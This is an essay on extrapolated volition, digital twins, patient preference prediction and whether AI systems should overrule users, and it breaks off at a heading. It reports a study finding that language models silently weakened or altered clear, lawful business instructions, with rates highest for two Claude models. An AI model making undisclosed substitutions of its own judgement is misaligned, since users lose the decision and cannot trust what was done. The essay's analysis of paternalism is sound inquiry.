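June Ku's formal metaethics involves finding the decision algorithm a person's brain is running. The algorithm includes higher-order decisions about what to value or how to decide. Ku defines a person's rational utility function as the one the algorithm would arrive at if it made these higher-order decisions better and nothing unrelated distorted the person's values. Fred's view that hatred is never a reason to kill could count as higher-order, so improving his decisions might remove the influence of his hatred. A blow to the head that changed his values would be an unrelated distortion.

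Somebody has to specify which distortions are unrelated, and Carlsmith's example of the novel that turns altruists into egoists shows how hard that can be. A comment on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* also objects that people's fundamental norms may do little to settle their moral views. Those views may depend much more on the status competitions people take part in, which could also make people want to stop further reflection from changing their views. The commenter preferred Christiano's definition because it assumes less about the nature of ethics.

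In 2019, Armstrong proposed assembling a person's values from partial preferences, which are judgements that one imagined situation is better than another that differs from it in some respect. The program collects many of these, adjusts their weights to reflect the person's preferences about their own preferences, puts them on a common scale and adds them up. Suppose Fred prefers Detroit to Salt Lake City by 3 points when he thinks about his family, and Salt Lake City to Detroit by 2 when he thinks about mountains, so Detroit is ahead by 1 point. If Fred wishes he were more of an outdoor person, and the program doubles the weight of his preference about mountains, Salt Lake City is ahead by 1 point instead.

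Armstrong's proposal is less ambitious than Christiano's, because it aims at an adequate summary of values the person largely has already. The main objection is that the result depends on the weights, and there is no obviously correct way to set them. The choice of scale would matter little in practice if all reasonable scales gave similar answers, but in Fred's case they don't. Making a large collection of preferences consistent may also take an impractical amount of computing, and combining preferences can produce circles like the one in Ana's parliament.

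### A model detailed enough to be a person

A more detailed model of a person should give better predictions, but a detailed enough model might have experiences of its own. Running a thousand such models of Ana for fifty years each would create 50,000 years of life, some of it spent in addiction or grief, and switching the program off might end a thousand lives. In Iain M. Banks's novel *The Hydrogen Sonata*, most civilisations that can build such simulations either avoid doing so or leave them running indefinitely.

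In 2004, readers often raised with Yudkowsky the problem that predicting a person might require creating a conscious copy of them. He replied that he could imagine other people, at least roughly, without creating new people in his imagination, so some prediction is possible without a conscious copy. Even a conscious copy would not make prediction perfect, because quantum randomness would normally make it diverge from the original.

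He accepted that a ban on conscious models might limit how accurately an AI could predict an individual. He thought it very unlikely, for instance, that an AI could foresee someone walking into a barbershop in Spokane five years later. A rough model might still be enough to predict that Ana will hate night shifts, but small errors have much longer to grow in a forecast of what she would value after fifty years of reflection.

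Yudkowsky also worried that unconscious models might be systematically wrong. Using them might make it impossible to start extrapolating at all, or to predict people's answers to particular moral questions, including what counts as a conscious simulation. The AI needs to know what counts as conscious before it knows which models it may build, so its programmers would have to give it a cautious provisional rule that isn't based on anyone's extrapolated volition.

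In 2013, Yudkowsky admitted that he had no good idea how an unconscious model could value conscious experiences. A program comparing a person's possible lives has to judge how much the joys and griefs in them matter, and an unconscious program would have no joys or griefs of its own to consult. Yudkowsky said that finding consciousness less mysterious had not helped him much with this problem, and he compared the task to modelling how things get wet without modelling any water.

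The program could learn about familiar experiences from what people say. Many people have described farming, surgery and grief, and Ana's reactions to things she has already lived through would show how far she resembles those people. But a future drug or a redesigned brain might make possible experiences that nobody has described. To learn what those were like, the program might have to let someone have them, in the real world or in a simulation.

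## How well existing programs predict a particular person

Before relying on a program to predict what they would want after decades of reflection, someone might ask how well it predicts what they would say today. Researchers have tested this on several thousand people. They usually give a large language model information about a person, have it answer new questions as that person would, and compare its answers with the person's own. Many of them call such a model a digital twin.

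### Two hours of conversation

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, recruited 1,052 Americans from a wide range of backgrounds. An AI interviewer asked each of them about their life and views on society for about two hours. A language model then received the transcript and answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes. It picked the same option as the person 68.85 per cent of the time, compared with about 27 per cent for random guessing.

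When the participants took the survey again two weeks later, they repeated 81.25 per cent of their answers. Dividing the program's accuracy of 68.85 per cent by that figure gives the study's best-known result, that the program predicted participants' answers 85 per cent as accurately as the participants repeated them. On the same scale, a program given only their age, gender, race and politics scored 71 per cent.

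A November 2026 revision of the study, which used the model Claude Opus 5.5, added a harder comparison than random guessing. Always giving the most common answer was right 59.3 per cent of the time. A program with both interviews and survey answers reached 72.8 per cent, and the participants' own consistency was 79.5 per cent. The extra information helped, though the program could come close to looking up some of the answers. The transcripts contained the answer to about one question in ten, and grounds for inferring it in about four in ten. For example, a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

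The same information did not help with five economic games, in which participants made choices such as how much money to share. On a scale from 0 to 1, the program's predictions using interviews and surveys were off by 0.29 on average. Predicting the average choice for everyone was off by 0.28, while people's own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21. A program that learned Ana's values from conversation might therefore be right about her opinions and still misjudge how she would act when being generous meant giving something up.

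### Accuracy scaled by people's own consistency

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) is the largest public dataset of this kind. The researchers asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. In a later session they repeated 88 of the questions, taken from classic experiments on judgement and a study of shopping choices. The twins, programs meant to imitate each participant, had to predict the answers to those 88, with partial credit for near misses. They scored 71.72 per cent, compared with 81.72 per cent for people's own repeated answers and 59.17 per cent for random guessing.

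Dividing by people's own consistency gives 71.72 ÷ 81.72, or about 88 per cent. But random guessing scores 59.17 ÷ 81.72, or about 72 per cent, on the same scale. A more informative figure is how much of the distance between the baseline and people's own consistency the program covers:

(71.72 − 59.17) ÷ (81.72 − 59.17) = 12.55 ÷ 22.55 ≈ 56 per cent.

| | Toubia and colleagues | Park and colleagues, 2026 revision |
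|---|---|---|
| Program's raw accuracy | 71.7% | 72.8% |
| People's own consistency | 81.7% | 79.5% |
| Baseline | 59.2% (random guessing) | 59.3% (most common answer) |
| Program, scaled by consistency | 88% | 92% |
| Baseline, scaled by consistency | 72% | 75% |
| Distance covered from baseline to consistency | 56% | 67% |

It makes sense to divide a program's accuracy by the person's own consistency, because no program can predict every answer from someone whose answers vary from day to day. But a program can be more accurate than the person is consistent. Suppose someone answers "yes" to a question four times in five, at random. Two of their answers will match 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a program that always predicts "yes" will be right 80 per cent of the time. Its scaled score would be 118 per cent (80 ÷ 68), although its prediction relies only on which answer the person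 usually gives.

### Predicting Ana or predicting everybody

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran 19 new studies with 1,784 people from the same dataset. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article or apply for a job. Digital twins given a person's answers to all 500 questions scored 0.748, where 1 is perfect. Twins given only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, a difference that could easily be chance, and a model with no information about the person scored 0.734.

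The full twins ranked people better than the demographic twins did. For each outcome, Peng and colleagues calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and the real ones, which is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. It averaged 0.20 for the full twins and 0.15 for the demographic ones. The researchers give an example of how ranking can improve without accuracy improving. Two similar people rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic twins might answer 3 for both, while full twins might answer 3 and 5. Every prediction is one point off, but the full twins show who feels less in control. Better ranking could help a company choose whom to send an advertisement, but Ana needs the program to be right about her.

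*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) explains why high scores can coexist with such weak correlations. Suppose people rate jazz at 60 out of 100 on average, and Ana rates it at 80, a deviation of 20. A program that predicts 60 for everybody will be fairly close for most people without using any information about them. In all four datasets examined, predicting the average of the other participants' answers beat the language models by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. The models' predictions accounted for only 1.8 to 10.8 per cent of the variation in people's deviations from the average.

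These deviations seem to be mostly stable, rather than noise that no program could predict. When people in Toubia and colleagues' data answered the same questions again, about 61 per cent of the variation persisted from one session to the next. Most of the persistent part concerned particular questions. For example, someone might like jazz more than most people do but dislike coriander. The twins recovered about a tenth of it, while people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58 per cent. Training two of the models further on human answers made them worse at recovering it, even though one model's answers then varied almost as much as people's do.

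Ahn and colleagues' result seems to conflict with the revised study by Park and colleagues, in which the program clearly beat the most common answer. The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. Park and colleagues mostly asked about social attitudes, which the interviews and surveys had covered at length. Ahn and colleagues also found that the twins predicted people's support for policies far better than their answers to other questions. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which tested predictions of people's answers to personality questionnaires, likewise found that models' predictions often stayed close to the average, and that a low average error did not prove that a model could predict individuals.

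A program predicts a person best when it has evidence closely related to the question. Little such evidence exists about what someone would want after fifty years of thought, so a program might fall back on what people in general would want. That would serve an unusual person badly. For example, the program would probably recommend that a mathematician who wants to count blades of grass do something else, whether or not reflection would change her mind.

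### Better answers than the person would give

Some of the twins' errors look like idealisation. In Toubia and colleagues' study, 98.8 per cent of the twins correctly answered that 54 African countries belong to the United Nations, which many of the people they represented did not know. Similarly, a twin of Fred that picked box B because the model had information about the diamond would match his volition while failing to predict his choice.

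It is often unclear whether a twin has corrected a mistake or replaced a value. Toubia and colleagues asked people to imagine a flu that kills 10 per cent of those who catch it, and a vaccine that prevents the flu but kills 5 per cent of those who take it. About 45 per cent of people refused the vaccine, but only 4 per cent of twins did. If the people who refused had misjudged the risks, the twins' answer may be closer to what those people would say on reflection. If they thought it worse to die from their own decision than from a disease, the twins replaced their values.

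Other differences between digital twins and the people they modelled are hard to defend as corrections. Peng and colleagues found that the twins were more trusting of other people, more accepting of hiring by algorithm and less bothered by targeted advertising. These tendencies came from the language model, and a person's idealised self need not share them. In the revised study by Park and colleagues, richer information about people reduced seven measured distortions by about half, but did not reduce the tendency to make overly rational choices in the economic games.

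### Relatives who have to guess

When a hospital patient can no longer make decisions, a relative often has to predict what the patient would have chosen and choose that, a standard called substituted judgement. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates the factual question of what the patient would have decided from the moral claim that doctors should act on the answer. In Yudkowsky's terms, answering the factual question requires only a short-distance extrapolation, because it assumes that the patient can decide again but has the same values.

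Because an unconscious patient can't confirm a relative's guess, researchers ask people who can still make their own decisions what treatment they would want in imagined illnesses, and separately ask their relatives to predict the answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a review of 16 such studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and relatives or other surrogates. More than nine in ten scenarios involved treatment needed to keep the patient alive. A systematic review cited in *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* put surrogates' accuracy at 68 per cent. Surrogates chosen by patients were no more accurate than those assigned by law, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand made no significant difference.

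Evidence on whether such discussions improve accuracy is mixed. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a 1994 study of 50 pairs in which earlier discussion was associated with a 29 per cent increase in accuracy. Across the dementia studies it covers, median agreement was 71 per cent and ranged from 33 to 100 per cent.

High agreement can be as misleading here as in the studies of twins. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 patients said whether they would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke, and 195 said yes. Their surrogates predicted 192 answers (96 per cent) correctly, but someone who assumed that every patient wanted the drug would have got 195 right. Surrogates identified only one of the five patients who would have refused it. Kappa, a statistic that is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.18. For the question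 of whether to join a certain type of clinical trial, kappa was −0.02.

### A program that predicts patients' wishes

Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical aid in 2014. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains that researchers would survey many people about their background, attitudes and treatment preferences, then use the results to estimate what a similar patient would want. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* describes the common objection that decisions should reflect the patient's own values rather than correlations with race, age or social class.

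To meet this objection, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, proposed training a language model further on material by or about the patient. In a 2026 reply to critics, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, they said they had not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype. They pointed to one that Starke and colleagues had built with somewhat different methods, which reached an average accuracy of up to 70.6 per cent. That is slightly above the 68 per cent for surrogates, but the figures come from different studies, so they don't show that the program would predict a patient's preferences more accurately than the patient's own family.

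Earp and colleagues also cite a study in which a model given interview data predicted people's preferences with about 85 per cent accuracy. This appears to be Park and colleagues' original scaled score. The raw figure, 69 per cent, is the relevant one for a family that wants to know how often the program will be wrong.

Critics also point out that small changes in the wording of a request, such as making it more polite, can alter a language model's answer. Earp and colleagues reply that developers can test for this, and that people are also sensitive to wording. This reply is fair, but the testing still has to be done. Critics also object that a program can't understand the reasons behind a patient's preferences. This is a stronger objection to the claim that using the program respects the patient than to the claim that its predictions are accurate. Other worries are about privacy and whether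 a patient's social media posts show what the patient really valued.

Earp and colleagues accept that nobody can fully check a prediction about an incapacitated patient. The patient may die, or may recover with views that the illness has changed. Preferences can also change before the crisis, so even a perfect record of what a patient once said would not always match what they would say now. A review cited in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* found that about 30 per cent of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care in ways that were hard to predict.

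### Predicting answers after people learn more

All these tests compare predictions with people's actual answers. Even a perfect score would not settle what Ana values, because the same behaviour fits many sets of values, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved. No one could compare a prediction about her fully informed self with that self's real answer, either. The closest available check is whether programs can predict how people's answers change after they learn or think a little more.

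Political scientists tried something similar before language models existed. They modelled how opinions vary with political knowledge among otherwise similar people, then estimated what everyone would think if well informed. Sturgis (2003), in *Knowledge and collective preferences*, compared this method with a deliberative poll, in which people answer a survey, study and discuss the issues, then answer again. The two methods gave broadly similar estimates of informed public opinion when applied to the same respondents. This is encouraging, but it only shows agreement about the public as a whole. The statistical method assumes that an uninformed farmer would come to think as informed farmers do, which may be false of any particular farmer.

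In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) tested language models against America in One Room, a 2019 deliberative poll of 526 registered voters. They gave each model 13 facts about a participant and asked it to answer as that person, before and after reading balanced information. On five questions about the opposing party, the real participants became slightly less hostile, but none of the five models reproduced the change.

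| | Average change in hostility (0–10 scale) | Difference from the real change |
|---|---|---|
| Real participants | −0.21 | |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 | 0.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 | 1.15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 | 1.21 |

A forecast that nobody would change their mind would have been off by 0.21, a smaller error than any model's. Wali and Tayyab also replaced the political briefing with articles on subjects such as gardening, chess and the history of pasta. The hostility simulated by GPT-5.1 and Gemini then fell by 0.75, more than three times the change in real people who had studied and discussed politics. So a change in a simulated person's answer doesn't show that the model has inferred how the information would affect that person. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, since the real participants also took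 part in organised discussions, and all five models are now old.

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) reports similar trouble with newer models. In 2017, a South Korean panel considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Among panel members who took a side, 57.0 per cent favoured resuming at the start, 59.3 per cent after studying the issue and 59.2 per cent after three days of deliberation. Jang and colleagues built 498 simulated citizens from the recorded age, sex, province, occupation and party of real respondents, and ran the experiment with six models, including GPT-6-sol and Claude Haiku 5.5.

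The simulated citizens' initial support for resuming ranged from 29 to 89 per cent, depending on the model. After they read summaries of both sides' arguments and debated in groups of six, a majority opposed it in every model, and final support was 10 to 29 percentage points too low. Simulated citizens who never saw anyone else's arguments ended up with similar views. Telling the models how each person had originally answered made the final result more accurate, but mostly because the simulated citizens stuck to the side they had been given. For the surveys after the first, Jang and colleagues could compare only group totals, because the organisers had not released individual answers.

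People's later answers also depend on how they learn. *DeliberationBench* (2026) measured changes in people's political views over 4,088 conversations with language models and compared them with changes in earlier deliberative polls on the same questions. On the questions from one of those polls, America in One Room, people's views became more spread out after the conversations but less spread out after the poll. A program that predicts what Ana would think if she knew more therefore has to specify whether she learns from a chatbot, a briefing or a group discussion with strangers.

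To test individual prediction, researchers could record Ana's views before a deliberative poll, have a program predict what her views will be after it, and compare the program's errors with those of two simple forecasts, one that she won't change and one that she will change as much as the average participant. Earp and colleagues suggest a similar test in medicine. Researchers would predict the treatment preferences of people at risk of losing the capacity to decide, ask them shortly before they lost it, and ask again if they recovered. But if a patient's answer after recovery differed from the prediction, the researchers would have to work out whether the program had been wrong about the patient or the illness had changed what the patient wanted.

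## Who decides when the program and the person disagree

Suppose a program predicts that Fred would, on reflection, refuse what he is asking for now. Fred reads the prediction, thinks about it and asks again. A more accurate program would not end this disagreement, because Fred can accept the prediction and still think the choice is his. The final decision could belong to Fred, to the program, to the company that built it, or to Fred as he was at some earlier time.

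### Friends and genies

Yudkowsky held that friends should accept an informed refusal, and he applied the same rule to politicians. He would not believe a politician who claimed to be following Fred's volition while Fred himself protested. He noted that society makes exceptions, for instance between parents and children, but called them dangerous.

Yudkowsky did not extend the rule to genies. A genie might explain to Fred why his wish is dangerous, but grant it anyway when he indignantly orders it to stop talking back. Yudkowsky denied that giving Fred such a genie would help him, and saw little moral difference between "murder by genie bottle and murder by bullet". Whoever gives Fred the genie can foresee what he will do with it, so the genie's warning doesn't clear them of blame.

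Friends predict each other badly, but a genie might do it much better. Giving in to Fred might also kill him, whereas friends can usually do only limited harm by giving in to each other. Both differences favour overruling Fred, but the first depends on the genie being a good predictor. Existing programs do not predict individuals nearly well enough for us to rely on that difference.

### Power without authority

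When a reader asked what would happen if someone disagreed with CEV, Yudkowsky answered that it "has no moral authority" and that he would have no obligation to move his own opinions towards it. The extrapolation might be wrong, or a different starting procedure might have given another result. He did think it silly, and even harmful, for people to argue with their own extrapolated volition, because they would be inventing objections to a good answer they would otherwise have reached. But he wanted people to work out their own philosophies, so he guessed that a CEV should "shut up and help" rather than argue with them or even show them its reasoning.

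Fred can therefore think what he likes, but if the system predicts that he will be horrified later, it may stop him from doing what he has decided to do. The system gives no explanation, so he has no reasoning to dispute. Denying it moral authority does little to help him, because it can still stop him.

Yudkowsky's main concession to the present person is the rule that a "do this" loses weight faster than a "don't" as the extrapolation moves further from that person. He also asked for less agreement to rule out a narrow part of the future than to steer people into one. Suppose Fred has 100 ways to spend next year. Forbidding one leaves him 99, while requiring one forbids the other 99, so a requirement needs much better evidence. This protects Fred well if he doesn't much care about the option he loses, but badly if it is a dangerous climb he has dreamed of since he was a boy. The protection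 might also be missing at the start, because Yudkowsky moved this rule, among others, out of the initial dynamic, saying only that they might still appear there.

Yudkowsky expected the conflict to fade as people became wiser and better informed. Their decisions would come to match their volitions, and their direct votes could then take over from the program. But people would then get the final say only once they would rarely disagree with the program.

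### The Last Judge

Yudkowsky also considered a human check, which he called the Last Judge. One person, chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, would look at the future the system was about to create and answer yes or no. He was not sure a judge would be needed once the theory of safe AI was finished, but he wanted builders to trust no part of the system until they had seen it outperform them.

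Under Yudkowsky's proposal, the judge may stop the system but not edit its output. The difference between stopping and editing shrinks if the builders can try again after each refusal. Picking one of three candidate futures supplies log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information about what happens, and picking one of 16 supplies 4 bits. Yudkowsky thought three tries acceptable but advised extreme reluctance to go as far as 16, because a judge who can keep refusing until a future suits them is steering the outcome. One drastic way Arbital suggests to stop anything except the judge's answer from getting out is to put the judge in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no.

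Arbital's main example shows why it is hard to decide whether anyone should look at the future a CEV system would produce before it acts. If the ancient Greeks had invented superintelligence and programmed in their own values, they would have asked for glorious deaths in battle. Suppose they build a CEV system instead, look at the future it would produce, and are horrified that nobody in it dies gloriously. They will want to overrule the system, although they built it to correct mistakes like this one. But if they virtuously refuse to look, they will miss any fault in the program, and a faulty program may turn their world into paperclips. Looking could also be dangerous, because a simulated future might contain something that takes over the mind of anyone who sees it.

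Looking at the future helps the Greeks only if they can tell a faulty one from a good one that shocks them. They could recognise that a world of paperclips was faulty, but many other cases would be harder. Yudkowsky imagined showing the America of 2000 to people from 1800. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended, but most of them would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether abolition had been a good idea if it led there. He thought something about a good future was certain to horrify people today too. The judge's horror is therefore weak evidence that the system has failed. Yudkowsky admitted that if he wrote down ten questions of the kind a judge might face, he would not get all ten right.

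When the volition is a single person's, that person is the obvious judge. A young Greek who hopes to die in battle might see himself at seventy, content growing olives, and reject that future. A veto would protect him from a faulty program, but it would also let him leave his own mistake uncorrected. He still has a better claim to a veto than the Greeks collectively had, because he is refusing a future only for himself, not for all their descendants.

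### A patient who has changed

Illness can make a person's present wishes conflict with their earlier ones. At sixty-five, Ruth signs a statement refusing any life-prolonging treatment if dementia leaves her unable to recognise her children. At seventy-eight she no longer recognises them, but she enjoys the garden and the radio. When she gets pneumonia and a nurse offers her antibiotics, she says yes.

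The case for treating her is that she is the one who will live or die. If her days are mostly pleasant, a hedonist will favour the antibiotics, and Heathwood's theory also supports giving them, since satisfying an old desire does nothing for a person who no longer has it. On the other side, Ruth wrote the statement when she understood what she was deciding, and her "yes" to the nurse may be little more than politeness. She also cared about how her life as a whole would end, and people can care about things they will not be there to experience.

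Extrapolation doesn't settle the matter, because it has to start from somebody's mind. A program modelling the present Ruth would have to restore her memory and understanding before she could use more knowledge, which would more or less rebuild the woman who signed the statement. If it changed less, it might find no view about treatment. Yudkowsky saw a similar problem with infants and people with Alzheimer's disease. Extrapolated on their own, they might lack the "moral and social complexity" to want what other people would call rescue.

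People sometimes accept being overruled. A man gives a friend his car keys before a party and demands them back at midnight, drunk. She refuses, and in the morning he thanks her. He authorised the refusal, and he can soon say whether she was right. Ruth authorised a refusal too, but she will never be well enough to confirm it. If her family treat the pneumonia now, they can reconsider at the next infection, but they can't reverse her death. That is a good reason to treat her if they are unsure what she wants, but if they reason this way every time, her statement will never take effect.

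The wider case against paternalism applies even when a program is benign and usually predicts well. Laukkonen and colleagues warn that a system designed to help people flourish may contain hidden assumptions about the good life and push users towards a narrow set of values in the name of kindness. A program that overrules people's objections also ignores some of the best evidence that it is wrong. And if people partly create their values by choosing, as Carlsmith thinks, a program that chooses for someone will occasionally choose wrongly and will also deprive them of chances to create their own values.

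### Warn, then do as asked

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, mostly leaves the final decision to the user. In October 2026 it revised its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. The Spec treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models also need to understand people's intentions and values, so that they can use good judgement when instructions don't cover a situation.

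Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the Spec passage that deals most directly with extrapolated wishes, about a user who might, on reflection, regret sending an angry email. The model should consider how the user would respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more carefully, and it can raise these points. But it must not treat its forecast of the user's eventual choice as the user's choice. OpenAI worries that a model that privately decides what someone really wants is substituting its own judgement for theirs. Mowshowitz takes the Spec to mean that the model should warn people who are about to do something foolish and then let them do it.

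This is close to the behaviour of the genie that Yudkowsky refused to call helpful, except that OpenAI's models have limits that users can't remove. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. OpenAI therefore decides the most dangerous cases. If Fred asks for something deadly, the model should refuse because the request crosses the company's boundary, whether or not a wiser Fred would object.

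Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on difficult cases. The email example has the same weakness, since hardly anyone would mind a single reminder. A harder case would be a user who sends such emails every week, regrets each one and has told the model to stop mentioning it.

OpenAI has acknowledged that models don't yet behave as the Spec describes, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Reuters. AlShikh (2026), in *I Know Better Than You*, found that some current models change what users ask for without telling them. The test covered 15 models from several companies and 145 clear, lawful business tasks, such as drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated, and measured how often a model silently weakened or altered the instructions.

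| Model | Share of tasks with a silent change |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 29.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 13.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 12.4% |
| Average of the 13 models other than Claude | 5.8% |

The gap was especially wide in human resources work, where the two Claude models made silent changes in 66.7 per cent of cases and the others in 5.1 per cent. When AlShikh challenged 65 of Claude's changes over several turns, the model admitted in about three-quarters of them that it had substituted its own judgement. These figures don't show whether the changes were bad, and some users might have welcomed a more cautious contract if they had thought about it. But people can't accept or reject a change they don't know about, so even a good silent edit takes the decision away from them.

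### Limits that a considered wish can't remove

Kazeev and Phan want some rules to hold regardless of what the user asks for or would want on reflection. They propose that an AI should aim for competence, which means solving the user's actual problem, but must stay accurate, honest and lawful.

They make honesty a fixed limit because a program that only weighed honesty against other things would sometimes lie. Suppose 70 per cent of patients finish a treatment if they hear its true chances of success, and 85 per cent if they hear an exaggerated figure. A program that scores one point for each percentage point, and loses points for lying, will lie whenever the penalty is below 15. With honesty as a fixed limit, the program can't choose the exaggeration however much good it would do. It can still choose what to emphasise and when to mention it, as an honest doctor would. It could describe the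 damage the angry email might do, but couldn't delay the email by pretending the server was down.

Kazeev and Phan contrast this with CEV. If a CEV system concluded that idealised people would approve of some well-meant deception, it would deceive, while their system would not. That refusal could hurt Ruth. Suppose that, before she became ill, she asked her family never to remind her that her husband was dead. When she asks where he is, a relative might say that he is at work. A program that followed Kazeev and Phan's rules could talk about him or change the subject, but it couldn't say he was at work, even though she made the request after careful thought and the truth would make her grieve all over again.

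The danger of programs that learn to tell beneficial lies is a strong reason for a general rule, but it doesn't make the rule right for Ruth. Kazeev and Phan also accept that honesty can't be absolute in practice. For example, a model is allowed to write a persuasive sales pitch but not to invent a customer's testimonial.

These limits are less decisive when the user has heard an honest warning and still wants to go ahead with a lawful plan that will probably fail. Kazeev and Phan let the user's goal determine what counts as success, so the program can criticise the plan but has no authority to replace the goal. This does not settle whether the program should then help with the plan.

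### Help that people agree to in advance

Laukkonen and colleagues, some of whom work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, would let each person choose how much resistance they want from the system. Some may want a system that simply follows instructions, while others may want one that supports their long-term development or holds them to their ethical commitments. The researchers distinguish guidance a person has consented to from goals that someone else defines or enforces on the person's behalf.

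They suggest training models to resist, when needed, a user's short-term preferences that conflict with the user's stated long-term goals. They also suggest that a model could use its memory to prioritise long-term projects over impulsive requests. Unlike CEV, this approach relies on goals the person has expressed and doesn't assume that their reflection has a single endpoint. If the sender of the angry email had earlier asked the program to hold back anything written in a rage, it could delay the email. Without such a request, it would have much weaker grounds for interfering.

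However, a stated goal can go out of date. Suppose that in January a novelist asks a program to block social media until she finishes her book, and in March she tells it to remove the block. She may be bored, or she may have decided to give up the novel. If she has given it up, she has no obvious reason to be bound by her earlier instruction, and enforcing it no longer helps her do what she wants. The program could try to predict which it is, but it would be simpler for her to set a rule at the start that any request to remove the block takes effect after 24 hours unless she withdraws it. This gives her time to change her mind if she was only bored, and makes her wait a day if she has given up the novel.

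## What happens to one person's wishes when everyone's are combined

Even if a program predicted exactly what Fred would want on reflection, it might not act on that wish. CEV is a plan for humanity, so the program would act only if enough other people would share the wish after the same extrapolation and few would strongly object. The word "coherent" refers to this condition.

### Numbers and strength

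Yudkowsky defines coherence as strong agreement among many extrapolated volitions, without strong disagreement to counter it. A wish counts for more if intense feeling or a settled philosophy supports it, and for less if it is muddled or hard to predict. A minor, muddled preference of 60 per cent of humanity might therefore lose to a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent. His essay gives no formula for weighing the two. If the program multiplied the number of people by the strength of their preference, the minority would win whenever its members cared more than six times as much as the majority.

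Preventing agreement is meant to be easier than creating it, so the 10 per cent might block the majority's plan without being able to carry out their own. Ruling out a narrow outcome also takes less agreement than bringing one about. A fairly small group could stop someone from painting an advertisement on the Moon, but almost everyone would have to agree before the system made the world speak Esperanto.

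Many wishes will never attract that much agreement. In Arbital's example, people's wishes agree on not being killed by a machine that makes paperclips, but differ on pizza toppings. The AI should stop the machine and leave the toppings to each person. That suits Fred at dinner, but it doesn't help Ana choose between the farm and surgery, because no shared human wish settles the question. She would need a personal CEV, or a general human wish that the system should advise individuals.

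Yudkowsky expected extrapolation to increase agreement, because knowing more would remove disputes that rest on factual mistakes. He also thought hatreds would tend to cancel out, as with Catholics and Protestants in Belfast who hated each other, while the wishes of people who loved everyone, such as Gandhi and Martin Luther King, would add up. But hatreds cancel only when the two sides are about equally strong. If nearly everyone despised a group that made up 1 per cent of humanity, the group's hatred would cancel very little of theirs. The group would have to rely on the rule that makes it easier to block a wish than to enact one, which Yudkowsky later took out of the initial dynamic.

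### Starting with everybody or with each person

A different scheme would give each person a share of the AI's help, directed by their own extrapolated volition. Yudkowsky thought this might make sense as a final arrangement, but not as the first one. The programmers would have to write the rules for how shares interact, including what counts as interfering with a neighbour and whether a chimpanzee counts as an individual. They would have to get these rules right the first time, because nobody could revise them if each person's volition controlled only their own share. A collective procedure can revise its own rules and can hand power back to individuals. Yudkowsky called an individual start "a one-way hatch" because he thought it impossible to move from there to a collective procedure.

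One reader objected that the collective procedure could coerce people. Yudkowsky asked whether a small minority's idea of an inalienable right should have power over people who didn't share it. The reader replied that the minority should have power only over themselves, and that libertarianism means not imposing your volition on others. Yudkowsky answered that the reader should go further and not impose libertarianism on humankind. He conceded that if libertarianism is correct, his design is wrong. He guessed that people would write a bill of rights into whatever replaced the initial dynamic, but he refused to write one himself because he expected to get at least three out of ten rights wrong.

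Yudkowsky's caution is a good reason not to fix detailed rules for ever, but individual control can return only if the majority wants it, so a lone libertarian can't bring it back. Under an individual scheme, people could still pool their shares by agreement. The only limit is that they couldn't bind a neighbour who refused. Yudkowsky regards that limit as a defect, while the libertarian wants the scheme because of it.

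Designers can also choose when to combine people's preferences. Nick Tarleton's *A Meta-Level Approach to Machine Ethics* (2010) defends Yudkowsky's approach but describes parts that remain underspecified. It treats CEV as a family of procedures that correct people's beliefs, let them reflect and combine their preferences. These three steps can come in six orders, and Tarleton saw no reason to expect the same result from each. Suppose one villager wants to drain a marsh because he thinks it spreads disease, a second wants the land for farming and a third wants to keep the marsh because she loves its birds. Combining their preferences first gives two votes to one for draining. If the program first tells the worried villager that the marsh is harmless, he may prefer to keep it, which would make the vote two to one against draining.

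In Yudkowsky's version, people also develop together during the extrapolation. Tarleton noted that designers could drop this requirement. The program could then extrapolate Fred by himself, do the same for everyone else, and have the extrapolated versions negotiate. Fred would have a definite volition before anyone could outvote him, which suits a personal CEV. However, some of the disputes in the negotiation might have disappeared if the people had talked first.

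### A selfish majority

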